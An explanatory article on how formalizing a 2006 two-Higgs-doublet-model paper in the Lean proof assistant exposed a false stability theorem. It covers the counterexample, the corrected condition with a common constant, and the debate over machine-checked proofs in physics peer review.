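# Formal verification as peer review for physics: the debate after the 2026 Bath finding

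## What is formal verification, and what happened in March 2026?

Formal verification is the use of a computer to check that a precisely stated claim follows, step by step, from stated definitions and assumptions. Until recently, it was used mostly by mathematicians and computer scientists. In March 2026, it exposed an error in particle physics. Joseph Tooby-Smith, of the computer science department at the University of Bath, was formalizing a widely cited 2006 paper, which meant translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step of a proof. The paper, "Stability and symmetry breaking in the general two-Higgs-doublet model" by Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel, is a standard reference on a popular extension of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. Its main theorem on stability is false. In *Formalizing the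 stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) writes that, to the best of his knowledge, this is the first non-trivial error in a physics paper found through formalization. He had intended the work as a "tick-box exercise" and chose this paper because its mathematical style led him to expect that it would be correct and easy to formalize. It was also one of the first research-level physics papers that anyone had tried to formalize. Because referees and twenty years of readers had missed the error, the finding raises the questions of how many other physics papers would fail the same test and whether machine checking should become part of peer review.

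### What a referee checks

When a physicist submits a paper, the journal's editor sends it to one or more specialist referees, who are usually unpaid and anonymous to the author. Each referee reads the manuscript and writes a report recommending publication, revision or rejection. Alex Kontorovich, a Rutgers mathematician and former journal editor, tells the Simons Foundation in *From Trust to Verification* that a journal evaluates two very separate things, whether the mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting. A physics referee also considers questions such as whether the approximations suit the problem and whether the result fits experimental findings.

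So referees spend only part of their time on correctness, and they check selectively. A referee may try a formula in a special case where the answer is known, see whether the units match, compare the result with earlier work, and redo a step that looks suspicious. Referees do not normally re-derive every line. The 2006 paper runs to nineteen journal pages, much of it matrix algebra, and reconstructing all of it would mean repeating a good part of the authors' work.

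Even when proofs are the whole point of a paper, referees check them unevenly. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (2025) complains that referees delay publication by random and often annoyingly long periods, either because they are checking the proofs or "so as to give the impression that they might be checking". It also recalls an old suggestion from the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn that if a machine has already checked the proof, referees can stop worrying about correctness and focus on whether the work is interesting and new.

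Most readers take a published result on trust, because nobody can verify everything they build on. Tooby-Smith found no sign in the later literature that the 2006 theorem was wrong.

### Why a Higgs potential needs a floor

The theorem concerns the energy of Higgs fields. In the Standard Model, a Higgs field fills all of space and gives many elementary particles their mass. Its value at any point is a pair of complex numbers, which physicists call a doublet. The two-Higgs-doublet model, or 2HDM, has two such fields, so describing their values at a point takes four complex numbers (eight ordinary ones).

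The potential gives the energy density of the fields when they take the same values everywhere. The fields tend to settle at the values where the potential is lowest, and the particles that physicists observe are small ripples around those values. If the potential has no lower bound, the fields can keep changing and releasing energy without limit. The theory then has no state of lowest energy to serve as empty space, so it cannot describe a world like ours. Physicists call a potential stable when it has a lower bound, and they discard versions of the model whose potential has none.

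Stability is easy to check for a potential with one variable, such as x⁴ − 10x². Near zero, the quadratic term lowers the energy, but further out the quartic term raises it again. The energy is lowest at x² = 5, where it equals −25, so the potential is stable. If the sign of the quartic term were changed, the energy would fall without limit as x moved away from zero.

The 2HDM potential also has a quadratic and a quartic part, but its shape depends on fourteen real numbers and it varies over eight dimensions. The quartic part may vanish along some directions while it grows along others, so nobody can tell by looking whether the energy has a lower bound. Physicists want a test that determines this from the fourteen numbers, and the 2006 theorem offered one.

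### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write mathematics as code so that a computer can check it. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. Other proof assistants include Isabelle and Rocq, but Lean is now the most popular among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres, describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

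Work in Lean starts with definitions. This is how Tooby-Smith defines a stable potential:

```
def PotentialIsStable (P : PotentialParameters) : Prop :=
  ∃ c : ℝ, ∀ H : TwoHiggsDoublet,
    c ≤ potential P H
```

The first line introduces P, a choice of the fourteen numbers, and gives the name "PotentialIsStable" to a statement about P that may be true or false. In the second line, ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for every". Together, the lines mean that the potential with parameters P is stable if there is a real number c such that, for every value H of the two Higgs doublets, c is less than or equal to the potential at H. In other words, the energy never falls below c. In the one-variable example above, c could be −25.

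The order of the symbols matters. Here c comes first, so a single c has to work for all field values. If the order were reversed, each field value could have its own c, and every potential would pass, because there is always some number lower than any single energy. A writer can switch between the two readings in English without noticing, but in Lean they are different statements, and a proof of one is not a proof of the other.

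A statement and its proof follow the definitions. For example, one short lemma in the Bath work states that the four-by-four table of numbers describing the quartic part of the potential is symmetric, meaning that the entry in row one, column two equals the entry in row two, column one, and so on. The proof is a single line of code that splits the claim into its sixteen cases and simplifies each using the definition of the table. If Tooby-Smith had mistyped a minus sign in one off-diagonal entry but not in its mirror image, that line would have failed.

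Commands like "split into cases" and "simplify" are called tactics. They save labor by building a much longer and more detailed proof behind the scenes. That finished proof goes to the kernel, a small core program that checks it against the rules of Lean's logic and accepts or rejects it. The division of labor is the reason why people trust the result. A tactic may be complicated, and an AI system may have written the proof, but whatever comes out still has to pass the kernel. (The kernel is software too, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions a bug in Lean of the kind that can let a false proof through.)

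Formal verification exposes gaps in an argument that a human reader might pass over. As someone writes a proof in Lean, the screen shows the available assumptions and the remaining goal. Each step must finish the goal or replace it with another, and the proof is complete only when no goals remain. A physics paper might contain the phrase "it is easy to see that" in place of an argument, and a reader who finds the claim plausible moves on. In Lean, the goal stays open however plausible the claim is, and the author has to supply the missing argument or discover that there isn't one. Lean allows a placeholder for an unfinished step but flags the theorem as incomplete.

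The gap in the 2006 paper was easy to miss. The energy can have a lower bound along each direction without having a single lower bound that holds for all of them.

Tooby-Smith (2024), in *HepLean*, contrasts Lean with LaTeX, the typesetting program in which most physicists write their papers. LaTeX prints "−1 + 1 = 2" as neatly as it prints a true equation. Lean does not compile a false proof, so it catches a lost factor of two or a wrong sign in a derivation, but it can miss a wrong definition. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, warn that Lean certifies only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and that a person still has to read the statement to check that it means what its author intended.

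### Why libraries make the work cheaper

Such programs have existed for decades, but for most of that time few researchers used them because translating proofs was so slow. Doing this by hand can take months or even years for one proof, Scientific American reported. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about twenty work-years, by Hales's count, and is about 500,000 lines long.

Formalizing a paper takes work partly because the paper leaves so much unstated. A physicist who takes the length of a complex vector relies on facts about complex numbers, square roots and vector spaces that no journal would print, but a proof assistant needs every one of them. If each project had to start from bare logic, hardly anyone would get as far as the Higgs field.

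Libraries remove most of that burden. Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean, began in 2017. Hales reports that it now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. According to Taylor (2026) in *Lean for the working mathematician*, it covers most of undergraduate mathematics and much of what graduate students learn. Anyone can cite its contents. Hales gives the example of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a basic fact about vectors used throughout mathematics, which an author can use simply by naming the library's theorem.

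Physlib does the same for physics. Tooby-Smith launched it in 2024 as HepLean, a library for high energy physics. It later became PhysLean, then took its present name when it merged with a library on quantum information. In *Physlib*, Tooby-Smith (2026) told fellow formalizers that the library held over 7,900 theorems and lemmas by November 2026.

The launch paper shows how the physics library builds on Mathlib. One of the physics library's first subjects was the CKM matrix, a three-by-three table of complex numbers that governs how quarks change from one type into another. Its defining property is that it is unitary, which means roughly that multiplying by it preserves lengths. Mathlib already had definitions of complex numbers and unitary matrices, along with proved facts about both, so the physics library could use them to define the CKM matrix without first developing that mathematics.

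Each formalization can save work on later ones. Physlib now contains the definitions of the two doublets, their potential and its stability, along with the counterexample to the 2006 theorem. Someone who wants to study a model with one more Higgs field, an extension that Tooby-Smith suggests, does not have to write those definitions again.

Tooby-Smith made "no extensive use of AI" in the formalization. People wrote and checked all of the code, which he considers added assurance that the Lean statements match the physics. Mathematicians were just starting to use language models for this kind of work. Taylor and a collaborator first tried it in February 2026 and had formalized two of their joint papers in Lean within a month.

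### Timeline

- **2006.** The *European Physical Journal C* publishes the paper by Maniatis and colleagues.
- **May 2024.** Tooby-Smith, then at Cornell University, presents HepLean. The paper lists easier review for mathematical correctness among the library's four expected benefits.
- **9 March 2026.** Tooby-Smith, now at Bath, posts a preprint (a paper made public before peer review) with the counterexample to the 2006 theorem.
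- **March and April 2026.** Press and blogs take up the finding. Machine Herald's *Lean Theorem Prover Catches First Non-Trivial Error in a Physics Paper* (2026), a news item written by an AI model, appears on 30 March. An undated blog post, *The Audit Era of Science Begins*, links to coverage in *New Scientist* and reports that the original authors have acknowledged the problem and plan a correction.
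- **16 April 2026.** The journal receives that correction from the Institute for Theoretical Physics in Heidelberg.
- **21 April 2026.** Tooby-Smith revises the preprint.
- **6 July 2026.** The journal publishes the *Correction* (2026), three weeks after accepting it and almost four months after the preprint.

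## What exactly was wrong in the 2006 paper?

Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues (2006), in *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, tested the Higgs potential one direction at a time. They asked whether the energy has a lower bound, or floor, along every straight line that leads out from zero field. If every line passed, they concluded that the energy has a floor overall. That conclusion does not follow, and a potential with only two variables is enough to show why:

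V = xy + y⁴

Like the 2HDM potential, this one has a quadratic part and a quartic part. On the line y = mx, it becomes mx² + m⁴x⁴. If m is positive or zero, this is never negative. If m is negative, the potential falls at first, then the quartic term raises it again, and its minimum is −1/(4m²). On the vertical axis, the potential is y⁴. It is therefore bounded below on every line through the origin. But the minimum is −25 for m = −0.1, −2,500 for m = −0.01 and −250,000 for m = −0.001, and it keeps decreasing without limit as m approaches zero, so no single lower bound holds for every line.

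The problem is easier to see along a different line, y = −1, where the potential is 1 − x and decreases without bound as x grows. This line does not pass through the origin, so a check of only lines through the origin would miss it.

The 2006 theorem fails in the same way, with eight dimensions instead of two and a good deal more algebra in between.

### From eight numbers to a size and a direction

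The algebra starts with a simplification, which is correct. The two doublets, Φ₁ and Φ₂, consist of eight real numbers, but the potential does not depend on all eight separately. The theory has a gauge symmetry, which means that certain rotations, applied to both doublets at once, change nothing physical. What survives such a rotation is the length of each doublet and their inner product Φ₁†Φ₂, a complex number that measures how far the two doublets line up. That makes four real numbers, and the 2006 authors arranged them like this:

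K₀ = ‖Φ₁‖² + ‖Φ₂‖²

K₁ = 2 Re(Φ₁†Φ₂)

K₂ = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂)

K₃ = ‖Φ₁‖² − ‖Φ₂‖²

Re and Im stand for the real and imaginary parts. Tooby-Smith calls the four numbers the Gram vector K. Its first entry, K₀, is the overall size of the fields, and the other three describe how the two doublets compare.

Not every set of four numbers can occur. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, and it follows that K₁² + K₂² + K₃² ≤ K₀². The converse also holds: any four numbers that satisfy this inequality, with K₀ not negative, come from some pair of doublets. The argument needs both halves. Without the converse, someone might find that the potential plunges at some value of K, only to learn that no actual fields produce that value. (The 2006 authors thought it "curious to note" that the allowed vectors fill the same shape as the forward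 light cone in relativity.)

Written in terms of K, the potential has only linear and squared terms:

V = Σ ξ_μ K_μ + Σ η_μν K_μ K_ν

The indices run from 0 to 3. The four numbers ξ and the ten independent entries of the symmetric four-by-four table η are the model's fourteen parameters. Each K is quadratic in the fields, so the first sum is the quadratic part of the potential and the second is the quartic part.

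The next step separates size from direction. If K₀ is zero, both fields vanish and V = 0, so there is nothing to check. Otherwise, divide the last three entries of K by the first to get k = (K₁, K₂, K₃)/K₀. This is a vector of length at most 1, or in other words a point in a solid ball of radius 1. The potential becomes

V = K₀·J₂(k) + K₀²·J₄(k)

where

J₂(k) = ξ₀ + Σ ξₐkₐ

J₄(k) = η₀₀ + 2 Σ η₀ₐkₐ + Σ ηₐᵦkₐkᵦ

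and the sums now run from 1 to 3. J₂ carries the quadratic part of the potential and J₄ the quartic part. The 2006 paper refers to k as a direction, even though its length can be less than 1. The name is reasonable, because keeping k fixed while K₀ grows amounts to multiplying both doublets by the same growing factor, which is a walk straight out from zero field.

### Condition C

For a fixed direction k, J₂ and J₄ are constants, and V is a parabola in K₀, starting from zero. If J₄ is positive, the parabola eventually rises, whatever J₂ is. If J₄ is negative, it falls without limit. If J₄ is zero, the parabola reduces to a straight line, which is bounded below only if J₂ is not negative.

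That is the whole of condition C. It requires that for every k of length at most 1,

J₄(k) > 0, or J₄(k) = 0 and J₂(k) ≥ 0.

The 2006 paper calls this condition "necessary and sufficient" for the theory to be at least marginally stable. The only justification is the claim, in the same sentence, that the condition is "equivalent to V ≥ 0 for K₀ → ∞ in all possible directions". This claim is true of each direction taken by itself. If J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, V is negative for K₀ between 0 and −J₂/J₄ and positive beyond that. But this threshold depends on k, and nothing in condition C stops it from growing without limit as k varies.

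The condition is necessary, because a potential that falls without limit in one direction has no lower bound, but it is not sufficient. Maniatis and Nachtmann repeated the claim that it is both in *Stability and symmetry breaking in the general n-Higgs-doublet model* (2015), for models with any number of doublets.

In the 2006 paper, the potentials that pass are of three kinds. A potential is stable in the strong sense if J₄ is positive in every direction, so that the quartic part alone guarantees a lower bound. It is stable in the weak sense if J₄ vanishes in some directions but J₂ is strictly positive in all of those. It is marginal if J₄ and J₂ both vanish in at least one direction. Many papers on stability consider only the quartic part, which is one reason the error did less damage than it might have.

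The strong sense of stability does not cover the minimal supersymmetric extension of the Standard Model, a much-studied theory that needs two Higgs doublets. The quartic part of its potential vanishes along a circle of directions, k = (cos φ, sin φ, 0), where only the quadratic part can keep the energy from falling without limit. A stability test for that model must therefore include J₂, and the theorem was meant to supply such a test for every 2HDM potential.

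### Why the strong and weak cases are safe

The 2006 paper gave no more proof for the strong and weak cases than for the marginal one, but its conclusion is true for those two. Maniatis and colleagues supply the missing arguments in the corrected version of their paper, and these show exactly where the reasoning fails for the marginal case.

They rest on the fact that a continuous function on a compact set has a smallest value, which it takes somewhere in the set. The ball of directions is compact, which here means that it is bounded and includes its own surface. On other sets, a continuous function may have no smallest value. For example, 1/x is positive for every x from 1 upwards, but it has no smallest value there because it gets ever closer to zero without reaching it.

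In the strong case, J₄ is positive everywhere on the ball, so its smallest value, m₄, is positive too. Let m₂ be the smallest value of J₂, which may well be negative. Then for every direction and every size,

V ≥ K₀·m₂ + K₀²·m₄ ≥ −m₂²/(4m₄).

The last expression is the lowest point of a single parabola and does not contain k, so the same lower bound holds in every direction. For example, if m₂ were −3 and m₄ were 0.5, the energy could never fall below −4.5.

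The weak case needs one more step. The directions where J₄ vanishes form a compact set on which J₂ is positive, so J₂ has a positive minimum m there. The ball splits into two regions, one where J₂ ≥ m/2 and one where J₂ ≤ m/2. In the first, J₂ is positive and J₄ is not negative, so V is never negative. The second contains no direction where J₄ vanishes, because J₂ is at least m in all of those. J₄ is therefore positive throughout this region, which is compact, so the argument from the strong case applies. V is bounded below in each region, and the lower of the two bounds holds for the whole ball.

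The same argument provides no cut in the marginal case. There, J₂ is zero at some direction where J₄ is zero, so m = 0, and the directions where J₂ is negative can come arbitrarily close to those where J₄ vanishes. J₄ may therefore be positive at every direction where J₂ is negative and still have no smallest value there, like 1/x for positive x.

### The counterexample

That only shows that the proof breaks down. To show that the claim is false takes a potential that satisfies condition C and has no floor, and Tooby-Smith found one:

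V = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂) + ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖⁴

The potential is an ordinary member of the 2HDM family. In the usual notation, λ₁ to λ₅ are all 2, λ₆ and λ₇ are −2, m₁₁² and m₂₂² are zero, and m₁₂² is the imaginary unit i. The quartic part is a fourth power, so it is never negative. It vanishes only when the two doublets are equal, and then the quadratic part vanishes too, because the inner product of a vector with itself has no imaginary part. Tooby-Smith expects that many readers "would naively think" the potential is stable.

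In terms of the Gram vector, the quadratic part is simply K₂. Expanding the square of the distance gives ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖² = K₀ − K₁, so the quartic part is (K₀ − K₁)². Dividing by the right powers of K₀ leaves

J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)².

The potential satisfies condition C. J₄ is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only where k₁ = 1. Since k has length at most 1, k₂ and k₃ must be zero there. J₂ is therefore also zero at that point, which condition C permits. The potential belongs to the marginal case because J₂ and J₄ are both zero at k = (1, 0, 0).

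To see the energy fall, look at directions close to that one but not equal to it. Take k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0) for a small angle θ. In terms of the fields, the two doublets have the same length and differ only by a phase: Φ₂ is Φ₁ multiplied by the complex number e^(−iθ). In this direction J₂ = −sin θ and J₄ = (1 − cos θ)², so

V = −K₀ sin θ + K₀²(1 − cos θ)².

This parabola has its lowest point at K₀ = sin θ / [2(1 − cos θ)²]. Putting that back into V gives −sin²θ / [4(1 − cos θ)²], and since sin θ/(1 − cos θ) equals cot(θ/2), the lowest energy in the direction θ is

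V = −¼ cot²(θ/2).

As θ shrinks, the cotangent grows without limit.

| θ (radians) | J₂ | J₄ | K₀ at the lowest point | Lowest V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.84 | 0.21 | 2.0 | −0.84 |
| 0.2 | −0.20 | 0.00040 | 250 | −24.8 |
| 0.02 | −0.020 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 250,000 | −2,500 |
| 0.002 | −0.0020 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹² | 250,000,000 | −250,000 |

Each time the angle becomes ten times smaller, J₂ shrinks by a factor of about ten and J₄ by a factor of about ten thousand. Because J₂, which pulls the parabola down, weakens much more slowly than J₄, which should stop the fall, the parabola falls for much longer before it turns.

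In every row of the table, though, the energy eventually turns back up. At θ = 0.02, it falls to about −2,500 at K₀ = 250,000, returns to zero at about 500,000 and is positive beyond that. At θ = 0 exactly, it is zero at every size. Along any fixed direction, the potential behaves well far enough out. The energy can keep falling only if the fields change direction as they grow, getting ever closer to (1, 0, 0) without reaching it.

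Therefore, no value of c can be a floor. For any c, we can choose θ so that ¼ cot²(θ/2) equals |c| + 1. The energy at the lowest point is then −(|c| + 1), which is less than c. Tooby-Smith's formal proof uses the same argument, producing a pair of doublets with energy −(|c| + 1) for each c.

Once somebody has written the potential down, there is also a way to see the fall without any trigonometry. Let s be a real number and take the doublets Φ₁ = (s, 0) and Φ₂ = (s − i, 0). Their difference has length 1 for every s, so the quartic part is stuck at 1. Their inner product is s² − is, whose imaginary part is −s, so the quadratic part is −2s. The total is

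V = 1 − 2s.

At s = 1,000 the energy is −1,999, and it keeps falling linearly as s increases. The path misses the origin and corresponds to holding y at −1 in the two-variable example. Checking this by hand takes about a minute, but it was hard to suspect that such a potential existed.

### The order of two words

In both statements below, V means K₀·J₂(k) + K₀²·J₄(k):

```
Stability:    there is a c such that, for every k and every K₀ > 0,  V ≥ c
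Condition C:  for every k, there is a c such that, for every K₀ > 0,  V ≥ c
```

The first line puts c first, as the Lean definition of stability does. The 2006 paper proves only the second line but asserts the first, which swaps the order of "there is" and "for every". Mathematicians call the first a uniform bound and the second a pointwise bound, a distinction that students of analysis learn in their first year.

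The swap is hard to make in Lean because anyone proving that a potential is stable must supply c before k is introduced. The obvious choice for c is the lowest point of the parabola, −J₂²/(4J₄), but J₂ and J₄ depend on k, so c cannot be defined that way. The proof instead needs a bound on this expression that holds for all k, and condition C does not provide one in the marginal case.

The authors would understandably have liked condition C to be enough because, as Tooby-Smith points out, it would have removed "there is a c" from the definition of stability. That would have left only a statement about three real numbers, k₁, k₂ and k₃, which is much easier to analyze.

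### The corrected condition

The repair keeps the constant. Suppose that J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive in some direction. Completing the square gives

V = J₄·(K₀ + J₂/(2J₄))² − J₂²/(4J₄),

and the lowest energy in that direction is −J₂²/(4J₄). For the potential to be stable, these lowest energies must not run away as k varies. Tooby-Smith therefore arrives at this condition: the potential is stable if and only if there is one constant c ≥ 0 such that, for every k of length at most 1,

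J₄(k) ≥ 0, and if J₂(k) < 0, then J₂(k)² ≤ 4c·J₄(k).

The energy then never falls below −c. Because the inequality does not divide by J₄, it also covers directions in which J₄ is zero. In those directions it requires J₂² ≤ 0, which rules out a negative J₂. The new condition therefore includes everything in condition C and also requires a common constant.

The counterexample fails this condition because no fixed constant c is large enough for every θ. In the direction θ, the ratio J₂²/J₄ is cot²(θ/2), so c would have to be at least 24.8 at θ = 0.2 and at least 2,500 at θ = 0.02.

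Some other marginal potentials are stable. One example replaces the quartic part of the counterexample, ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖⁴, with (‖Φ₁‖² + ‖Φ₂‖²)·‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖². J₂ is still k₂, but J₄ is now 1 − k₁ instead of (1 − k₁)². Both functions still vanish at (1, 0, 0), and J₄ is still positive everywhere else, so condition C cannot distinguish the two potentials. But k₂² ≤ 1 − k₁² = (1 − k₁)(1 + k₁) ≤ 2(1 − k₁). So J₂² ≤ 2J₄ in every direction, c = ½ is sufficient, and the energy never falls below −½. A test that uses only the signs of J₂ and J₄ cannot separate this stable potential from the unstable one. It also has to compare how fast the two functions approach zero.

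Maniatis and colleagues reached an equivalent condition in their corrected text. For the marginal case, they require a positive constant C with J₂² ≤ C·J₄ wherever J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, which is the same inequality with C in place of 4c. (This constant is unrelated to the name "condition C".) They also replaced directions with paths, proving that in the strong and weak cases, and in no others, the energy goes to infinity along every path on which the fields grow without limit, including paths that keep changing direction.

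The drawback is that a physicist must now find the constant, or prove that none exists, for each marginal potential. Tooby-Smith considers it an open question whether a simpler exact test is possible.

### From condition C to Theorem 1

Condition C is a step in the 2006 argument, not the theorem itself. Checking it directly would mean looking at infinitely many directions, so the authors replaced it with a procedure that needs at most ten checks. If J₄ is negative anywhere on the ball, it is negative at its minimum, which can occur only at a stationary point, either inside the ball or on its surface. The authors label each stationary point by a Lagrange multiplier u and give a function f(u) that equals J₄ at that point. If f is positive at all of these points, Theorem 1 classes the potential as stable in the strong sense. If f is negative at any of them, the potential is unstable. If f is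 zero somewhere and negative nowhere, the result depends on the smallest value of J₂ at the points where f is zero. A positive value means stability in the weak sense, a negative value means instability, and in the original version zero meant "marginal stability".

For the counterexample, f(u) = u + 1 − 1/(1 − u), and the list has two entries, u = 0 and u = 2. They correspond to the directions (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), where J₄ is 0 and 4 respectively. Since f(0) = 0, the next step is to check J₂ at (1, 0, 0), which is also 0. The original Theorem 1 therefore classifies the potential as marginally stable, even though its energy is 1 − 2s for every s.

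The section of the 2006 paper that contains the theorem begins by stating that a stable potential must be bounded from below, and ends by calling the theorem "a complete characterisation of the stability properties" of the model. This makes it hard to defend the theorem as true by definition, with "marginally stable" serving only as a label for potentials that satisfy condition C. The authors did not try this defense. In their corrected text, they thank Tooby-Smith for pointing out "a missing condition". They now state in the theorem that the marginal case "is not decided by this criterion alone" and refer the reader to the inequality with the constant.

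### What the Lean code covers

Tooby-Smith's preprint presents its argument as thirty numbered items in two columns, with English on the left and Lean on the right. Five of the items are inputs that a reader has to accept as the right starting point: the two doublets, the parameters of the potential, the potential itself, the definition of stability and the parameters of the counterexample. The other twenty-five build on those and include the facts about the Gram vector, the rewriting of the potential in terms of J₂ and J₄, the proof that the corrected condition is equivalent to stability, and the proof that condition C is necessary. The last item is the statement that a potential can satisfy condition C in every direction and still not be stable.

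The thirty items do not include Theorem 1. Tooby-Smith did not formalize it, or the steps that lead to it from condition C, because he thought this would add little once the condition had failed. The computer has therefore checked that condition C is not sufficient for stability, but the claim that Theorem 1 is false rests on a short human argument. Stopping there seems reasonable, since the argument consists of evaluating f at two points. The thirty items also leave out the compactness proofs for the strong and weak cases, which appear only in ordinary mathematical prose.

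## Did the error matter for physics?

The error probably mattered very little for physics. Tooby-Smith wrote in the first version of his preprint that he did not expect a large impact on later results, since many authors test only the quartic part of the potential. The impact should also be small because the 2006 theorem gives a wrong answer only for some potentials that lie exactly on the boundary between stable and unstable.

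### How rare the bad potentials are

A marginal potential must satisfy two exact equations in its fourteen parameters, one from J₄ and one from J₂. Parameters picked at random will practically never satisfy both, and a tiny change can break them. For example, adding εK₀² to the counterexample, with ε small and positive, makes J₄ positive in every direction, so the potential is stable in the strong sense. Subtracting εK₀² instead makes J₄ negative at (1, 0, 0), so the original theorem correctly classes the potential as unstable.

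Most marginal potentials are stable anyway. Near the direction where both functions vanish, J₂ usually changes in proportion to the angle from that direction, while J₄ grows at least as fast as the angle squared. The ratio J₂²/J₄ then stays bounded, as the corrected condition requires. The theorem fails only if J₄ is flatter than quadratic there. In the counterexample, J₄ grows as the fourth power of the angle, which requires a further coincidence among the parameters.

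A change of variables also makes the counterexample look much less respectable. Replace Φ₁ and Φ₂ with (Φ₁ + Φ₂)/√2 and (Φ₂ − Φ₁)/√2, and the potential becomes

V = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂) + 4‖Φ₂‖⁴

In this form, the potential has no fourth-power term in Φ₁ alone. Physicists normally require the coefficient of that term to be strictly positive, so they would reject the potential at the first step.

The obvious place to look for damage is the minimal supersymmetric model, because supersymmetry itself forces J₄ to vanish in some directions there. The 2006 authors applied their theorem to it and obtained the condition ξ₀ > √(ξ₁² + ξ₂²). This is stability in the weak sense, where the theorem is right, and it agrees with what physicists already knew. Only the case of equality is in doubt. There, J₂ is never less than ξ₃k₃, and J₄ is never less than (g² + g′²)k₃²/8, where g and g′ are the two coupling strengths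 of the electroweak force. So wherever J₂ is negative,

J₂² ≤ [8ξ₃²/(g² + g′²)]·J₄

The factor in brackets does not depend on the direction, so the energy has a lower bound. The original theorem gave the right answer here too, though its proof did not justify it.

### Symmetry breaking and masses

Most of the 2006 paper is about locating the lowest point of the potential, determining which symmetries the fields break there, and calculating the masses of the Higgs particles. In his April revision, Tooby-Smith writes that the error does not affect these results "in any major way".

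The masses depend on how the potential curves around its lowest point, not on how it behaves at very large field values. For example, the squared mass of the charged Higgs particle is 2u₀v₀², where u₀ is the Lagrange multiplier at the lowest point and v₀ is the usual strength of the Higgs field, about 246 GeV.

Symmetry breaking needs more care because the paper gives a rule for picking the global minimum from a list of candidates, and a potential that is unbounded below has no global minimum. The original text assumed at this point only that the potential was stable, although an earlier step had already used the weak condition. The corrected version restricts the analysis from there on to potentials that are stable in the strong or the weak sense, which always have a global minimum.

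### The revision and the correction

In March, Tooby-Smith wrote that formalization had revealed an error "invalidating their main theorem". That was accurate, since a theorem that fails in one case is false, but a reader could have concluded that the whole stability test was useless. The revision of 21 April states that the error affects only the marginal case, on the boundary between stable and unstable potentials. It also thanks the 2006 authors and Igor Ivanov, a specialist in models with several Higgs doublets, for discussions; the March acknowledgments mentioned none of them.

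The authors responded quickly. Their *Correction* reached the journal 38 days after the preprint appeared, before Tooby-Smith had revised it.

People who cite a paper do not automatically learn that it has been corrected. *Fate of Metastable Vacua in the Type-II Two-Higgs-Doublet Model* (July 2026) lists the 2006 paper without a correction, though it notes errata for several others. The correction may have come out too late to be included.

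### How working physicists test stability

Few physicists had to change anything. *Global analysis of a minimally extended scotogenic model* (2026), on a proposed link between dark matter and neutrino masses, derives its stability conditions on the premise that "it is enough to consider the quartic terms". *Electroweak Thermal Histories in the Minimal Type-II Seesaw Model* (2026) also relies on the quartic terms, with strict inequalities. It adds that if one of these becomes an equality, the quartic part vanishes along some direction and the lower-order terms determine what happens along it. This is correct for that direction, but the counterexample shows that a physicist would have to check neighboring directions too.

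Jurčiukonis, Lavoura and Milagre (2026) mention the finding in a footnote to *Assessing boundedness from below in the Z2 × Z2-symmetric three-Higgs-doublet model*. They write that anyone who allows the quartic part to be zero must also make sure that the quadratic part is not negative there. This is the check in condition C, and they do not explain why passing it is not enough. They cite Tooby-Smith for the warning that this "may be tricky" and instead require the quartic part to be strictly positive. Their test avoids the problem but rejects some stable potentials, including that of the minimal supersymmetric model.

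The quartic part of the general 2HDM potential has ten real parameters. With three doublets it has 45, and nobody has found an exact test in terms of those 45 parameters. Jurčiukonis and colleagues study a more symmetric version with thirteen parameters, and even there they have only a series of necessary conditions. These conditions classify about 99.999% of potentials correctly, and a neural network classifies close to 99.9% correctly. A physicist who accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, or even in a hundred thousand, has no practical reason to worry about an error confined to a boundary that random sampling never hits.

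Pena-Vico, Quezada-Calonge and Sanz-Cillero (2026), in *Theoretical constraints on beyond Standard Model extensions of the Higgs potential*, come closer to the marginal case. They cite the 2006 paper as a source of stability conditions and do not mention its error. Most of their analysis uses strict inequalities for the quartic part, but an appendix brings in the quadratic terms for a 2HDM whose potential stays the same when one doublet changes sign. They write it as

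V = −σ₁x − σ₂y + ½x² + ½y² + ρxy

where x and y are the squared lengths of the two doublets, suitably rescaled, and ρ depends on how the doublets line up. If ρ can fall to −1 but no lower, the quartic part can shrink to ½(x − y)², which vanishes when x = y. What remains of the potential is −(σ₁ + σ₂)x, and the authors accept the potential if σ₁ + σ₂ is negative.

Because that inequality is strict, they stay within the weak case and avoid the error. They exclude the marginal case, σ₁ + σ₂ = 0, but could safely have included it. In that case the potential is at least −σ₁(x − y) + ½(x − y)², which never falls below −σ₁²/2, so all the marginal potentials in this model are stable.

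Pena-Vico and colleagues also note that quantum corrections can shift the limit on ρ. This is another reason not to attach much physical meaning to a potential that lies exactly on the classically calculated limit.

### Would someone have found the error anyway?

Physicists had found other errors in this specialty long before anyone formalized it. A close comparison is Kristjan Kannike's 2016 paper on vacuum stability, which gave conditions for the quartic part of a 2HDM potential with real couplings. Kannike had assumed that when the two doublets are parallel, it is enough to check two values of the phase between them. But the quartic part can reach its lowest value at another phase, which adds a condition. *Erratum to: Vacuum stability of a general scalar potential of a few fields* (Kannike 2018) supplied that condition. The paper was still disputed in 2024, when Kannike posted a rebuttal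 to a critical note about it.

Kannike's mistake, like the one in the 2006 paper, was to check too little, but it probably mattered more for physics. It concerned the quartic part of the potential, which everybody uses, and when an inequality is missing there, a whole region of unstable potentials generally passes as stable.

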